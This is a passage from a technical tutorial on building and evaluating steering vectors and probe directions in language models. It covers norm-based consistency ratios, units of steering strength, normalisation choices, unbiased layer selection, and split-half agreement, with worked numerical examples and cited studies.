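With contrast pairs, the norm also helps to show whether the pairs agree. Let Dᵢ be the activation difference within pair i. The consistency ratio is the norm of the mean difference divided by the average norm of the individual differences:

R = ‖(1/n) Σ Dᵢ‖ / ((1/n) Σ ‖Dᵢ‖)

R is 1 if all the differences point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. Suppose 100 differences each have length 10 and are all at right angles to one another. Their sum has a squared length of 100 × 10² = 10,000, so its length is 100. Their mean therefore has length 1, and R is 0.1. If they all pointed the same way, the mean would have length 10.

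For differences of equal length whose average cosine with one another is ρ,

R = √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Unrelated differences therefore give a ratio of about 1/√n, which is 0.45 for five pairs and 0.045 for 500, so small samples inflate the ratio as they do the norm.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the inverse of this ratio in layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, using 500 contrast pairs from each of 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. In the sets where steering worked best, the individual differences were about twice as long as their mean, so R was about 0.5. In the sets where it worked worst, they were more than four times as long, so R was below 0.25. If the differences within a set had equal lengths, these ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.25 and 0.06. The lengths followed a roughly bell-shaped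 distribution in every set, so a few extreme pairs don't explain the results.

Part of this relationship follows from how Braun measured steerability. The measure is how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rises as the coefficient on the raw vector goes from −1.5 to 1.5. Inconsistent pairs give a shorter vector, so each step in the coefficient is a smaller push. However, Braun also counted the prompts on which steering moved the answer the wrong way, which should depend less on the vector's length. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across data sets, and it was lower where the differences had higher cosines with their mean. (For differences of equal length, the average of these cosines equals R.)

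A high ratio doesn't guarantee better steering. When Braun put an instruction for or against the behaviour before each question and left out the answer, the differences became much more consistent. For most data sets, ten pairs then gave a vector whose cosine similarity with the full-data vector was above 0.95. But no prompt format steered clearly better than the others. A likely reason is that the same two instructions appear in every pair and add the same difference to each, whether or not that difference helps with steering.

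The ratio also depends on how closely the two messages in each pair match. If a researcher pairs formal and casual messages at random, the differences have a typical length of √(200 + 9) = 14.5, and R approaches 3/14.5 = 0.21 in large samples. If the messages in each pair share 80% of their variance, the typical length is √(40 + 9) = 7 and R approaches 0.43, although δ is the same. The ratio is most useful for comparing data sets with the same prompt format and the same kind of pairing.

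### Three units of strength

Researchers report steering strength in three main units:

- **Raw coefficient:** the number that multiplies the vector. Its meaning depends on whether the vector is d, d̂ or something else.
- **Multiple of the class gap:** the length of the added vector divided by ‖d‖. A value of 1 moves the average negative activation to the positive average.
- **Relative strength:** the length of the added vector divided by the typical norm of the activations it is added to.

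Suppose the activations in the running example have a typical norm of 20. "A coefficient of 2" could then mean three very different interventions:

| What the coefficient multiplies | Length added | Class gaps | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw vector d | 7.2 | 2.0 | 36% |
| Unit vector d̂ | 2.0 | 0.55 | 10% |
| Unit vector × activation norm | 40 | 11 | 200% |

The class gap is a natural unit for a single concept because it relates the intervention to differences in the data. It works poorly for a weak concept with few examples, whose apparent gap is mostly noise. Relative strength is better for comparing layers or models because it accounts for the size of the activations.

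If vectors for several concepts are rescaled to the same length, the same coefficient no longer moves activations by the same number of class gaps for each concept. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, built directions for seven behaviours in four models and found that their raw norms varied by behaviour and layer. To make coefficients comparable within a layer, Raj rescaled each direction to the average norm of the seven. With only two behaviours, whose norms were 2 and 6, both vectors would get a length of 4. A coefficient of 1 would then move activations by two class gaps for the first behaviour and two-thirds of a class gap for the second.

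Directions can also be added together, and the length of the sum depends on the angles between them. Three unit vectors at right angles have a sum of length √3, or 1.73, while three identical ones have a sum of length 3. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, combined three unit vectors whose sum had length 1.91. With a coefficient of −500, the sum therefore added a vector of length 955, about as long as one of the unit vectors with a coefficient of −1,000.

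### The same coefficient in different models

Raw coefficients are especially misleading for comparing models, because the norms of both the direction and the activations can differ. Wu and colleagues built directions for concepts such as Paris in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Adding the raw direction with the same coefficient displaced the activations by 12% to 27% of their norm, depending on the model, with no clear trend by size.

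In Wu and colleagues' simplest analysis, steering appeared to work better in larger models. This analysis used raw vectors, a fixed layer and coefficient, and the probability of the target concept's first token. The trend was no longer significant when they changed any one of these choices. For instance, it lost significance even with raw vectors when they compared the target concept's probability with a control concept's. The mismatched units therefore contributed to the apparent trend but don't fully explain it. When they used relative strength and chose the settings on separate concepts, the estimated slope was still positive, but its confidence interval included zero.

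Different model families can have very different activation norms. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three models with features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into many separate directions. They chose a range of coefficients for each model according to its average activation norm over prompt tokens:

| Model | Average activation norm | Largest coefficient in the range | Relative strength |
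|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | 1,000 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 400 | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 10 | 29% |

The features were unit vectors, so a coefficient of 10 was a substantial intervention in the Llama model but only 0.6% of the activation norm in Qwen.

### Which activation norm to use

Relative strength also depends on which tokens are used to calculate the typical norm. In Qwen, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an average norm of 1,577 over prompt tokens, including those of the chat template, but only about 840 over response tokens. A vector of length 1,000 therefore has a relative strength of 63% on the prompt and 119% on the response. Adding a vector at right angles to an activation multiplies the activation's norm by √(1 + η²), where η is the relative strength. The predicted increase is therefore 18% with the prompt average and 56% with the response average. The measured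 increase was 57%, which the researchers attribute to the smaller norms of response activations.

A few extreme tokens can also distort the average norm. If a text has 19 ordinary tokens with norm 20 and a start token with norm 400, the average is 39. An intervention set to 25% of that average would be about 49% of an ordinary token's norm. Using the median or leaving out the start token avoids this problem.

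Norms recorded at the final layer can be misleading because many models end with RMSNorm, a step that divides each activation by its root-mean-square value and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. In the library version that Yen used, the last entry in the list of layer activations was recorded after this step. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average norm fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28, the last entry. A vector of length 40 would have a relative strength of 10% at layer 27 but appear to have one of 15% at layer 28. The learned weights can also change the direction, so a vector built from activations after this step shouldn't be added to the residual stream before it.

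The length of the added vector can be the same for every token or vary with each token's norm. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, multiplied a unit vector by a chosen fraction of the average norm of the negative activations, so every token received the same vector. Xenos and colleagues instead used a fraction of each steered token's own norm. Suppose the fraction is 20%, the average norm is 25, and two tokens have norms of 10 and 40. The fixed method adds a vector of length 5 to both, which is 50% of the smaller norm and 12.5% of the larger. The per-token method adds vectors of length 2 and 8, which are each 20% of the token's norm.

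### Equal relative strength doesn't mean equal effect

Relative strength predicts some side effects of steering. Among interventions that kept accuracy loss on three benchmarks within a set limit, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.82 between relative strength and the increase in prediction error on Wikipedia text.

But interventions with the same relative strength can have different effects at different depths in the model. Raj also steered one behaviour at a time with a relative strength of 20% and measured how much the other behaviours changed. The average change was about 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the vector was added 42% of the way through the model, but 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths tested.

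Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the effect of an intervention depends on its direction, even at similar strengths in the same layer. Subtracting three Qwen features together turned 7 of 72 responses into text filled with placeholders, while random directions that changed the activation norm about as much did this to 6 of 2,400. Wu and colleagues caution that adjusting for the activation norm makes models more comparable but doesn't guarantee an equal effect on their behaviour.

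Researchers can also match interventions by their effect on the output, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, calculated on unrelated prompts. This measures disruption more directly than vector length does, but it depends on the prompts and requires running the model. Raj used it to match random directions to the steering vectors. The relative strength is still worth reporting, because other researchers need it to apply a vector of the same size.

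### Three kinds of normalisation

"Normalised" can refer to the direction, to the activations used to build it, or to the activations during steering. Each kind discards different information.

Normalising the direction discards only the size of the gap, and storing the norm makes this reversible.

Normalising every activation before averaging discards differences in norm between the classes and between individual examples. Without normalisation, activations with larger norms have more influence on the average. Suppose the classes have the same average direction, but the positive activations have norm 22 and the negative ones norm 20. The difference between the raw class means points along the shared direction, while normalising the activations first makes the difference zero. The two methods can therefore give different directions, and storing the final vector's norm doesn't recover the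 discarded differences.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), Aparin and Gaintseva tested how much concept information is lost when activations are normalised. They trained linear classifiers for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Classifiers trained on normalised activations were about as accurate as those trained on raw ones, while classifiers trained on the norm alone performed close to chance. Normalisation therefore loses little information about these concepts, but the result could differ for others.

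Normalising each token before averaging can help when a few tokens have extreme norms. In the earlier example with messages of 20 and 40 tokens, the start token added a confound of length 10, while the concept difference had length 3. If ordinary tokens have norm 20, normalisation reduces these lengths to about 0.03 and 0.15, so the confound is about a fifth as long as the concept difference instead of three times as long. Normalising only the average over each message does not fix this, because the start token has already affected that average.

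Preserving the activation norm while steering discards part of the original activation. Suppose an activation starts at right angles to the concept direction, and steering raises the cosine between them to 0.7. If the norm stays the same, the part at right angles to that direction must shrink to √(1 − 0.7²), or 71% of its original length. Reaching the same cosine by only adding the concept direction leaves that part unchanged and increases the norm by 40%.

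Aparin and Gaintseva compared these two options using the same target cosine for every token. For large changes in direction, preserving the norm often led to much higher perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) and lower accuracy on a knowledge test. With a target cosine of 0.7, making the steered activation 20% longer than the original reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Across the lengths they tried, the effect on the target behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a longer activation can retain more information unrelated to the concept. In the example above, a 20% increase would raise the other part from 71% to 86% of its original length.

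However, 20% was the largest increase they tested, so the best value could be higher. The results also differed when they added one fixed vector to all tokens instead of setting the cosine for each token, and restoring the original norm afterwards then made little difference. Preserving the norm therefore doesn't automatically make steering safer, and it is a choice to test and report.

### What to store

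The record should include numerical precision because it can affect the averages. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. If a program adds 500 ones and stores the running total in bfloat16, the total stops at 256, because the next representable number is 258 and 257 rounds down to 256. Converting activations to 32-bit numbers before averaging avoids this error.

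Model precision can also differ between studies. Yen used a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. Wu and colleagues compared 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and found similar steering effects, 4.9 and 4.3 on their scale, with overlapping confidence intervals. This suggests that the choice between 16 and 8 bits has little effect on steering for that model and those concepts, but it doesn't show that the raw norms match.

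For the running example, a complete record could look like this:

| Item | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw vector and norm | d before rescaling; 3.61 | Gives the class gap in the sample |
| Class counts and total variances | 50 and 50; 100 and 100 | Correct the norm for noise |
| Spread along d̂ | Standard deviation of 1 in each class | Shows how much the classes overlap |
| Typical activation norm | Median of 20 over message tokens, without the start token | Converts a coefficient into relative strength |
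| Layer | Output of layer 14 of 32, counting from 1 | Identifies where to read or add the vector |
| Token positions | All message tokens, averaged within each message first | Makes the averages reproducible |
| Preprocessing | Model version, chat template, any normalisation, and which mean was subtracted | Can change both length and direction |
| Numerical precision | Model in bfloat16, averages in 32-bit numbers | Helps explain small differences between runs |

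## Choosing the layer and strength on separate data

Choosing a layer by its score on the test texts tends to inflate the reported score, even if those texts weren't used to build the direction. Suppose a researcher builds a direction at each of a model's 32 layers, tests all 32 on the same new messages, and reports the best AUROC. Each layer's AUROC is a fair estimate on its own, but the highest of the 32 is too high on average because picking the maximum favors layers whose scores were raised by noise. The same bias arises when researchers use test scores to choose the token position, the sign of the direction or the steering strength.

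### How far the best layer exceeds chance

Take a concept that doesn't exist and a test set of 50 messages per class. The AUROC at any one layer averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.058. If the scores at different layers were independent and roughly Gaussian, the best of m layers would average

0.5 + 0.058 × E(m)

where E(m) is the expected maximum of m independent standard normal values. It is 0 for one value, 1.42 for eight and 2.07 for 32.

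| Independent tries | Average of the best AUROC | Chance that the best is 0.60 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 16% |
| 8 | 0.58 | 29% |
| 32 | 0.62 | 75% |
| 128 | 0.65 | over 99% |

Real layers aren't independent. Each one adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and every layer's score comes from the same test messages. Suppose the noise in any two layers' scores has correlation ρ. The noise at layer l, in standard deviations, is then √ρ·z₀ + √(1 − ρ)·zₗ, where z₀ is common to all layers and the zₗ are independent. The common part moves every layer equally and averages to zero, so only the independent part inflates the maximum, which averages

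0.5 + 0.058 × √(1 − ρ) × E(m)

With ρ = 0.8, the best of 32 layers averages 0.55, about the same as the best of three or four independent layers. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, estimated that the effective number of tries ranges from 4.0 to 44.5 across a published set of 15 language models.

Choosing other settings along with the layer multiplies the number of scores compared. For example, comparing four token positions at each of 32 layers gives 128 scores. Flipping a direction whenever its AUROC falls below 0.5 raises the average AUROC for a single layer to 0.55, even when the activations contain no information about the concept. The labels already determine the sign of a difference-in-means direction, so there is normally no reason to choose it from test scores.

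The inflation is smaller for a strong concept because an AUROC near 1 varies less. In the running example, where the true AUROC is 0.96, the standard deviation is about 0.02. The best of eight equally good, independent layers would score between 0.98 and 0.99.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect of this practice on scores for models of EEG data (electrical recordings of brain activity). They compared the best test score at any stage of a model with the test score at the stage that did best on separate validation data. The difference averaged 0.034 over 36 cases and reached 0.191. In 9 cases, the stage with the best validation score did worse on the test data than the model's final stage. Choosing on test scores would have hidden this, since the best test score can't be lower than the final stage's. Some of the 0.034 may be a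 real loss instead of inflation, because a small or unrepresentative validation set can lead to choosing a worse stage.

The gap between the best layer's accuracy and the accuracy at a layer chosen on separate data is smaller with fewer layers and more data. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained classifiers to read properties such as a word's last letter from the activations of 16 language models. They compared 12 layers, using 800 examples per task, and the gap was only 0.001 to 0.019. For comparison, an accuracy measured on 800 independent examples has a standard deviation of at most 0.018.

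### Building, selecting and testing

The remedy is to divide the data into three sets. The building set supplies a direction for every candidate layer and token position, the selection set decides between them, and the test set scores the winner once. For 100 contrast pairs on 20 topics, with five pairs per topic, a researcher could assign whole topics like this:

| Set | Topics | Pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
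| Building | 10 | 50 | Compute a direction for each layer and position |
| Selection | 4 | 20 | Choose the layer, position and strength |
| Test | 6 | 30 | Score the chosen setting once |

After choosing the layer, the researcher can rebuild the direction at that layer from all 70 building and selection pairs, since none of them concerns a test topic. If pair members share 80% of their variance, as in the earlier example, this lowers the noise term from 0.8 to 0.57. The rebuilt vector will have a slightly different length, so the researcher should carry over the relative steering strength instead of the raw coefficient.

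The winning score on the selection set is inflated too, so it can't replace the test score. If the researcher tries another layer after a disappointing test result, the test set has become a selection set, and only new data can give a fair score.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steers a vision-language model with emotion directions, uses a three-way split of this kind and evaluates on the test set only once. It chooses the longest run of consecutive layers among the eight with the highest selection scores. The run must contain at least three layers, which rules out an isolated layer that happens to score well. This rule selected layers 22 to 24.

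Cross-validation within the building set can replace a separate selection set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a difference-in-means direction at all 32 layers. To detect a behaviour, it uses the layer with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation, or the earliest such layer if there is a tie. Each contrast pair stays within one fold. The final scores come from evaluation sets that play no part in choosing the layer.

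### Nested cross-validation for small data sets

If even one fixed test set would be too small, a researcher can put one cross-validation inside another. With the same 20 topics:

1. Set aside four topics for testing.
2. Divide the other 16 into four groups of four. Build a direction at every layer from three groups and score it on the fourth, then rotate until each group has been the fourth once.
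3. Choose the layer with the highest average score over the four rotations.
4. Rebuild the direction at that layer from all 16 topics and score it on the four test topics.
5. Repeat with a different four test topics until every topic has served as test data.

This requires building the direction 20 times at every layer and five more times at the chosen layers. Each build only averages stored activations, so it takes little compute. The average of the five test scores estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of layer. To get a final direction, the researcher repeats steps 2 and 3 on all 20 topics, then builds the direction from all their data at the chosen layer.

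A version that needs less compute runs ordinary cross-validation once at every layer and picks each fold's layer from the scores on the other folds. The choice of layer is not fully separate from the held-out fold, because the directions that produced those scores were built partly from that fold's texts.

### Choosing the steering setting on other concepts

Steering also requires choosing a strength, and the best strength can depend on the layer. Wu and colleagues chose both using concepts other than the ones they scored. They used 24 concepts, including cities, people, animals and abstractions such as freedom, in the same five Qwen3 models. They tested a grid of three layers, at 40%, 60% and 80% of the model's depth, and five strengths, from 0.25 to 4 times the typical activation norm. They divided the concepts into four groups, found the setting with the largest average effect on three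 groups, and scored the fourth group at that setting.

A concept passed if its direction made words for the concept more likely relative to words for a control concept, the control's direction did the reverse, and random directions did not produce the effect. The researchers also tried one fixed setting for all models, two-thirds of the way through the layers and with a strength equal to the activation norm. The shares of concepts that passed were:

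| Model size (billions of parameters) | Fixed setting | Setting chosen on other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.7 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With the setting chosen on other concepts, the average effect, measured as a change in log-probability, rose by an estimated 0.31 for each doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). The effect ranged from 6.9 to 17.2 in these models. The interval is consistent with no trend or with a total increase of about 3.3 from the smallest model to the largest. Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models. From the fixed setting alone, a reader might instead conclude that larger models are harder to steer.

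The procedure selected 80% depth for all five models, so the fixed layer was too shallow. The grid went no deeper than 80%, but the best layer was also near 80% in a separate sweep up to 90%. The best strength varied more between models.

The two columns aren't strictly comparable because they come from different analyses. The fixed-setting rates appear to come from an initial set of eight concepts, and with so few, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of 0.18 in the pass rate. The second column may therefore be steadier partly because it covers 24 concepts. The precision of the slope is also uncertain. A follow-up analysis with three test prompts per concept instead of six again gave a slope of 0.31, but with an interval from −2.87 to 4.05. That is eight times as wide as the interval with six prompts, although halving the prompts would normally widen it by a factor of no more than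 about 1.4.

### Choosing a strength under a limit on side effects

Raj used separate data to build vectors, choose settings and test the results. The sycophancy data had 900 contrast pairs for building the vector, 300 for validation and 300 for the test, while the corrigibility data had 204, 68 and 68. Raj also used separate selection and holdout questions for the benchmarks that measured damage to the model's other abilities, such as 1,500 of each from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

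Raj first chose the layer, using only the effect on the target behaviour. He scanned every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1, then searched nine neighbouring layers more finely with coefficients from −2 to 2. At the chosen layer, he picked the coefficient with the largest effect among those that kept the accuracy loss on three benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He then kept that setting fixed, even if it later failed the test.

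Across 109 interventions, the average change in the probability of the target answer was 0.125 on the validation data and 0.124 on the test data. Selection therefore barely inflated the validation average, probably because the effects were large compared with the noise in the validation sets.

The limits on accuracy loss were less reliable on new data. With the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 interventions still changed the target behaviour on test data, but only 9 (37.5%) also stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions. With limits of 3 and 5 points, 72.7% and 76.8% did both. One likely reason is that choosing the largest permitted effect favours settings close to the limit, where noise can determine whether they pass.

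The criterion was also strict because the lower end of the confidence interval had to stay within the limit. Suppose steering changes whether the model answers correctly on 5% of 1,500 questions, with gains and losses cancelling out. The lower end of the interval is then about 1 point below the measured change, so this harmless steering would fail a 1-point limit about half the time on each benchmark. Raj acknowledges that the low pass rate may partly reflect such uncertainty rather than real damage.

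The score used to choose a layer and strength should measure performance on the task the direction is meant for. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares classification and steering at different layers of speech models. In OpenAI's Whisper, a classifier for the speaker's sex was most accurate at layer 9, but steering helped most at layer 23. The rank correlation between the two measures across layers and strengths was 0.004. For speaker age in another model, HuBERT, classification was best at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, and the correlation was 0.64. A classification score may therefore narrow the search for a steering layer in some models, but it can't replace a steering test.

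### Why the best layer is unstable

Noël found that which layer is best can depend heavily on the test items a researcher uses. He reanalysed a 2026 study by Manek on evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use. Manek had reported that the depth of the best layer shifts with model size. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across a median of 26% of the layer stack, or about eight layers in a 32-layer model, and across as much as 83%. Between 1 and 11 different layers ranked best, depending on the model. The depth may still shift with model size, but the best layer's position is too unstable to show this.

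This happens when the layer curve is nearly flat at the top. If two layers' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.058 and their noise has a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.058 × √(2 × 0.2) = 0.037. So if eight layers have true AUROCs within 0.01 of one another, noise mostly determines which one scores highest.

When the curve is flat, picking the wrong layer also makes little difference. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on truthfulness and sentiment, the layer they used was within 0.006 AUROC of the best one in every model. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) reports that a layer chosen on 100 held-out examples performed within 0.3 percentage points of the best layer in an exhaustive search. *BLADE* (2026) selects four layers at a time to judge when a model has reasoned long enough. Ten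 selection runs picked largely different layers but had similar AUROCs, which the paper attributes to the same information being available at many depths.

With enough data, the best layer can be more consistent. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) locates the best layer for classifying truth at 64 to 80% of the depth in all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. With 100,000 labels, using the best layer instead of the last reduced the error by 0.018 to 0.085. But this range doesn't necessarily apply to other models. Raj selected steering layers at 63 to 70% of the depth in Qwen2.5, but at 35 to 52% in two Llama models and Mistral.

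### Correcting published scores for layer selection

A reader who has only the scores at each layer can estimate how much selection added and subtract it. Noël did this for a 2025 study by Chaudhary and colleagues, who reported a correlation of 0.600 between evaluation awareness and model size across 15 models. Each model's score was the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, so the test data determined both the layer and the sign. Larger models usually have more layers, which gives them more chances of a high score. In the table above, going from 8 to 32 independent tries raises the best AUROC from 0.58 to 0.62 even when there is no concept to detect.

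Noël estimated the score that selection alone would produce in each model. In the median model, it was 30% of the reported score. This estimate hardly rose with model size, and subtracting it reduced the correlation only from 0.600 to 0.561. The reported trend remains after this correction, although the individual scores were considerably inflated. Noël could not run a stronger check with null directions, which would have required the original texts and new runs of all 15 models.

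A researcher who has the scores of individual test examples doesn't need to estimate the number of independent layers. They can shuffle the test labels, recompute the AUROC at every layer, keep the most extreme value, and repeat this thousands of times. Each shuffle applies to all layers at once, so the resulting values already reflect the correlation between layers. Yen did this with 2,000 shuffles over 21 layers, and the observed maximum had a p-value of 0.0005, the lowest the test could give. This rules out a lucky choice among uninformative layers, but an unrelated direction might still separate the same examples.

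### When the selection data come from another source

The layer that scores best on a selection set may not be the best layer for other kinds of data. On the question data, Yen's logistic regression classifiers had an average held-out accuracy of 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. On the claims from biographies with an altered year, their AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. Choosing the layer by held-out accuracy would have missed the layer that transferred best.

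The transfer AUROC also differed sharply between adjacent layers, at 0.91 for layer 19, 0.63 for layer 20 and 0.48 for layer 21. When Yen regenerated the claims five times, the AUROC at a given layer had a standard deviation of at most 0.025, so randomness in the generated claims doesn't explain these differences.

Switching to layer 28 after seeing these results would bring back the original problem, because 0.98 is the best of 21 scores. A researcher with labelled biographies could choose the layer on half of the people and test it on the other half. Without labelled data from the intended use, a researcher can't reliably choose the layer, and a good score on the source used to build the direction is weak evidence about performance elsewhere.

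### What to report

The most useful thing to report is a plot of the score at every layer, on both the selection data and the test data, with the chosen layer marked. The plot shows whether the result depends on one layer or holds across many. Plotting the test scores does no harm if the researcher fixed the layer before seeing them and reports the score at that layer as the main result.

The report should also state the selection rule and all the options considered, including the layers, positions, signs and strengths that the researcher tried and abandoned. Noël wrote 12 implementations that all fitted one published description but differed in details such as which layers were included in the maximum and which tokens were excluded from the average. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single factor.

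A selection rule also needs to be tested on separate data if the researcher adopts it because of its results. In an earlier version of his paper, Noël recommended leaving the first and last layers out of the maximum. He had used the same outcome to choose this rule and to justify it, so he tested it on new prompts. The interval for its effect on the reliability of model comparisons included zero (−0.283 to 0.244), and he withdrew the recommendation.

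Finally, the report should give the spread of chosen layers, either from the rounds of a nested cross-validation or from repeating the selection on resampled topics. For the formality direction, it might state that the selection picked layer 14 in 30% of 1,000 resamples and a layer from 11 to 18 in 90%. A reader would then know that formality can be read across the middle layers of the model and that layer 14 is not special.

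## Checking that another sample or another wording gives the same direction

A good AUROC on new texts shows that a direction separates the classes, but another set of texts might still give a quite different direction. A researcher can measure sampling noise by rebuilding the direction from new texts of the same kind. Rebuilding it from texts that express the concept in other words shows how much the direction depends on the wording, since it can change greatly with the wording even when it is almost identical across samples.

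### Split-half agreement

Split-half agreement is the cosine between two directions built from non-overlapping halves of the data. In the running example with 50 messages per class, each half has 25 per class, so the noise term is 100/25 + 100/25 = 8. The two directions have an expected dot product of 9 and an expected squared length of 9 + 8 = 17 each. Their cosine is therefore about 9/17 = 0.53.

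This understates the quality of the full direction, which uses twice as much data. The Spearman–Brown formula, from the theory of psychological tests, makes the correction:

R = 2r/(1 + r)

With r = 0.53, R is 0.69. To see why it works, let S be ‖δ‖² and N the noise term for the full sample. Each half has a noise term of 2N, so r = S/(S + 2N), and substituting this into the formula gives R = S/(S + N). That is the expected cosine between two independent samples of the full size. It is also the squared cosine between d and δ, so its square root, 0.83, is the cosine with δ found earlier. The calculation doesn't require knowing δ, so it also works on real activations. (If the data contain confounds, the result is the cosine with δ + c.)

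| Messages per class | Split-half agreement r | Corrected to full size R | Cosine with δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

If the classes don't differ in the activations, the cosine between the directions from the two parts of a split averages zero. Its standard deviation for one split is roughly 1/√k, where k is the effective dimension. With 100 equally varying dimensions, that is 0.1, and averaging over many splits lowers it to about 0.07. At k = 4, the standard deviation for one split would be about 0.5, so a high cosine could easily be luck.

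As with the norm, related texts must stay in the same half. In the earlier example with ten templates per class and no concept, splitting the messages at random gives an agreement of about 0.5, nearly the same as for a real concept.

Braun compared directions from subsets of contrast pairs with a reference direction from all 500. For most of his 36 behaviours, 100 pairs gave a cosine above 0.9. But the reference included those 100 pairs, which raises the cosine. If the noise is independent across pairs, a cosine of 0.9 here corresponds to only about 0.76 between directions from two separate sets of 100. The directions stabilised with the fewest pairs for the behaviours that were easiest to steer.

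### Sentiment directions in three languages

In the sentiment study of Said and colleagues, each language had 100 contrast pairs, four on each of 25 topics. The researchers measured agreement on the fifteen topics that they had not used to choose the layer, averaging over 100 random divisions into groups of seven and eight. At the same layers, they trained logistic regression classifiers on the other ten topics and tested them on these fifteen. The results for the final token were:

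| Model | English: agreement, accuracy | Hausa: agreement, accuracy | Yoruba: agreement, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.85, 98% | 0.70, 77% | 0.10, 63% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.87, 100% | 0.76, 81% | 0.40, 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.80, 99% | 0.60, 81% | 0.19, 63% |
| AfroLlama | 0.74, 97% | 0.59, 87% | 0.33, 74% |

Agreement was highest in English and lowest in Yoruba in every model. This order also held in all 77 comparisons that the researchers could complete with other choices of topics, although these reused the same messages. The cause is unclear. Yoruba words split into more tokens than English ones (2.6 to 2.9 per word, against 1.1), but the languages also differ in other ways, including the amount of text used to train the models. Three native speakers per language wrote separate blocks of topics, so the splits can't separate the effect of a topic from that of its writer.

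The general Spearman–Brown formula, mr/(1 + (m − 1)r), predicts the agreement after multiplying the amount of data by m, where r is the current agreement. Raising the Yoruba agreement in the smallest model from 0.10 to 0.80 would take 36 times as many topics as one half contains, or about 270. This estimate is rough because the confidence interval for the current agreement runs from −0.10 to 0.30, which includes zero.

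### How prediction can succeed when the direction varies

The Yoruba classifiers all did better than chance, even in the model whose two half-sample directions were nearly at right angles. The running example shows how this can happen. Two directions built from separate sets of five messages per class have an expected cosine of 9/49 = 0.18. Yet each has a cosine of 0.43 with δ, so new messages from the two classes lie 3 × 0.43 = 1.3 standard deviations apart along it. With a cut-off midway between the class averages, each direction classifies about 74% of new messages correctly.

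How accurately a direction classifies messages depends on its cosine with δ. The agreement between two noisy directions depends on the product of their cosines with δ, which is much smaller than either one. The rest of each direction is noise that differs between samples. This noise lowers accuracy only moderately because new messages vary no more along it than along any other direction.

Another possible explanation, which Said and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that different topics contain different features that predict sentiment. One half of the data could then emphasise gratitude and the other excitement, and both would help to identify pleased messages.

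Logistic regression weights were less reproducible than the mean difference in all 23 combinations of model, language and pooling method that had a usable layer. For English in the smallest model, agreement was 0.52 for the weights and 0.86 for the mean difference. The comparison somewhat favours the mean difference, because the researchers chose the layers where its agreement was highest.

### Reproducible directions that contain something else

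A confound present in both halves raises the agreement between them. In the earlier data set with a 70/30 topic mix and 50 messages per class, the topic difference raises the split-half agreement from 0.53 to about 0.72 but lowers the cosine between d and δ from 0.83 to 0.55. A researcher who chose between the data sets with and without the topic difference by agreement alone would pick the confounded one. The AfroLlama direction described earlier, which almost coincided with text length, is an extreme real case.

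Comparing a direction's agreement across samples with its similarity to the directions for related concepts can show that it is reproducible but not specific to its concept. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) makes this comparison for emotions in a speech model, using recordings of ten speakers and building the two directions in each pair from different halves of the speakers. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65 with each other, and the cosine between anger and surprise was 0.60, so the anger direction mostly represents something the two emotions share. For sadness, the cosine between its own two directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine with the nearest other emotion. When all ten speakers contributed to every direction, the directions for different emotions were more similar, and the paper attributes roughly a third of that similarity to the shared speakers.

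### Noise when comparing two contrasts

Two directions from different data can have a low cosine even if their true directions are identical. If the errors are independent, the expected cosine is approximately

(true cosine) × √(R₁R₂)

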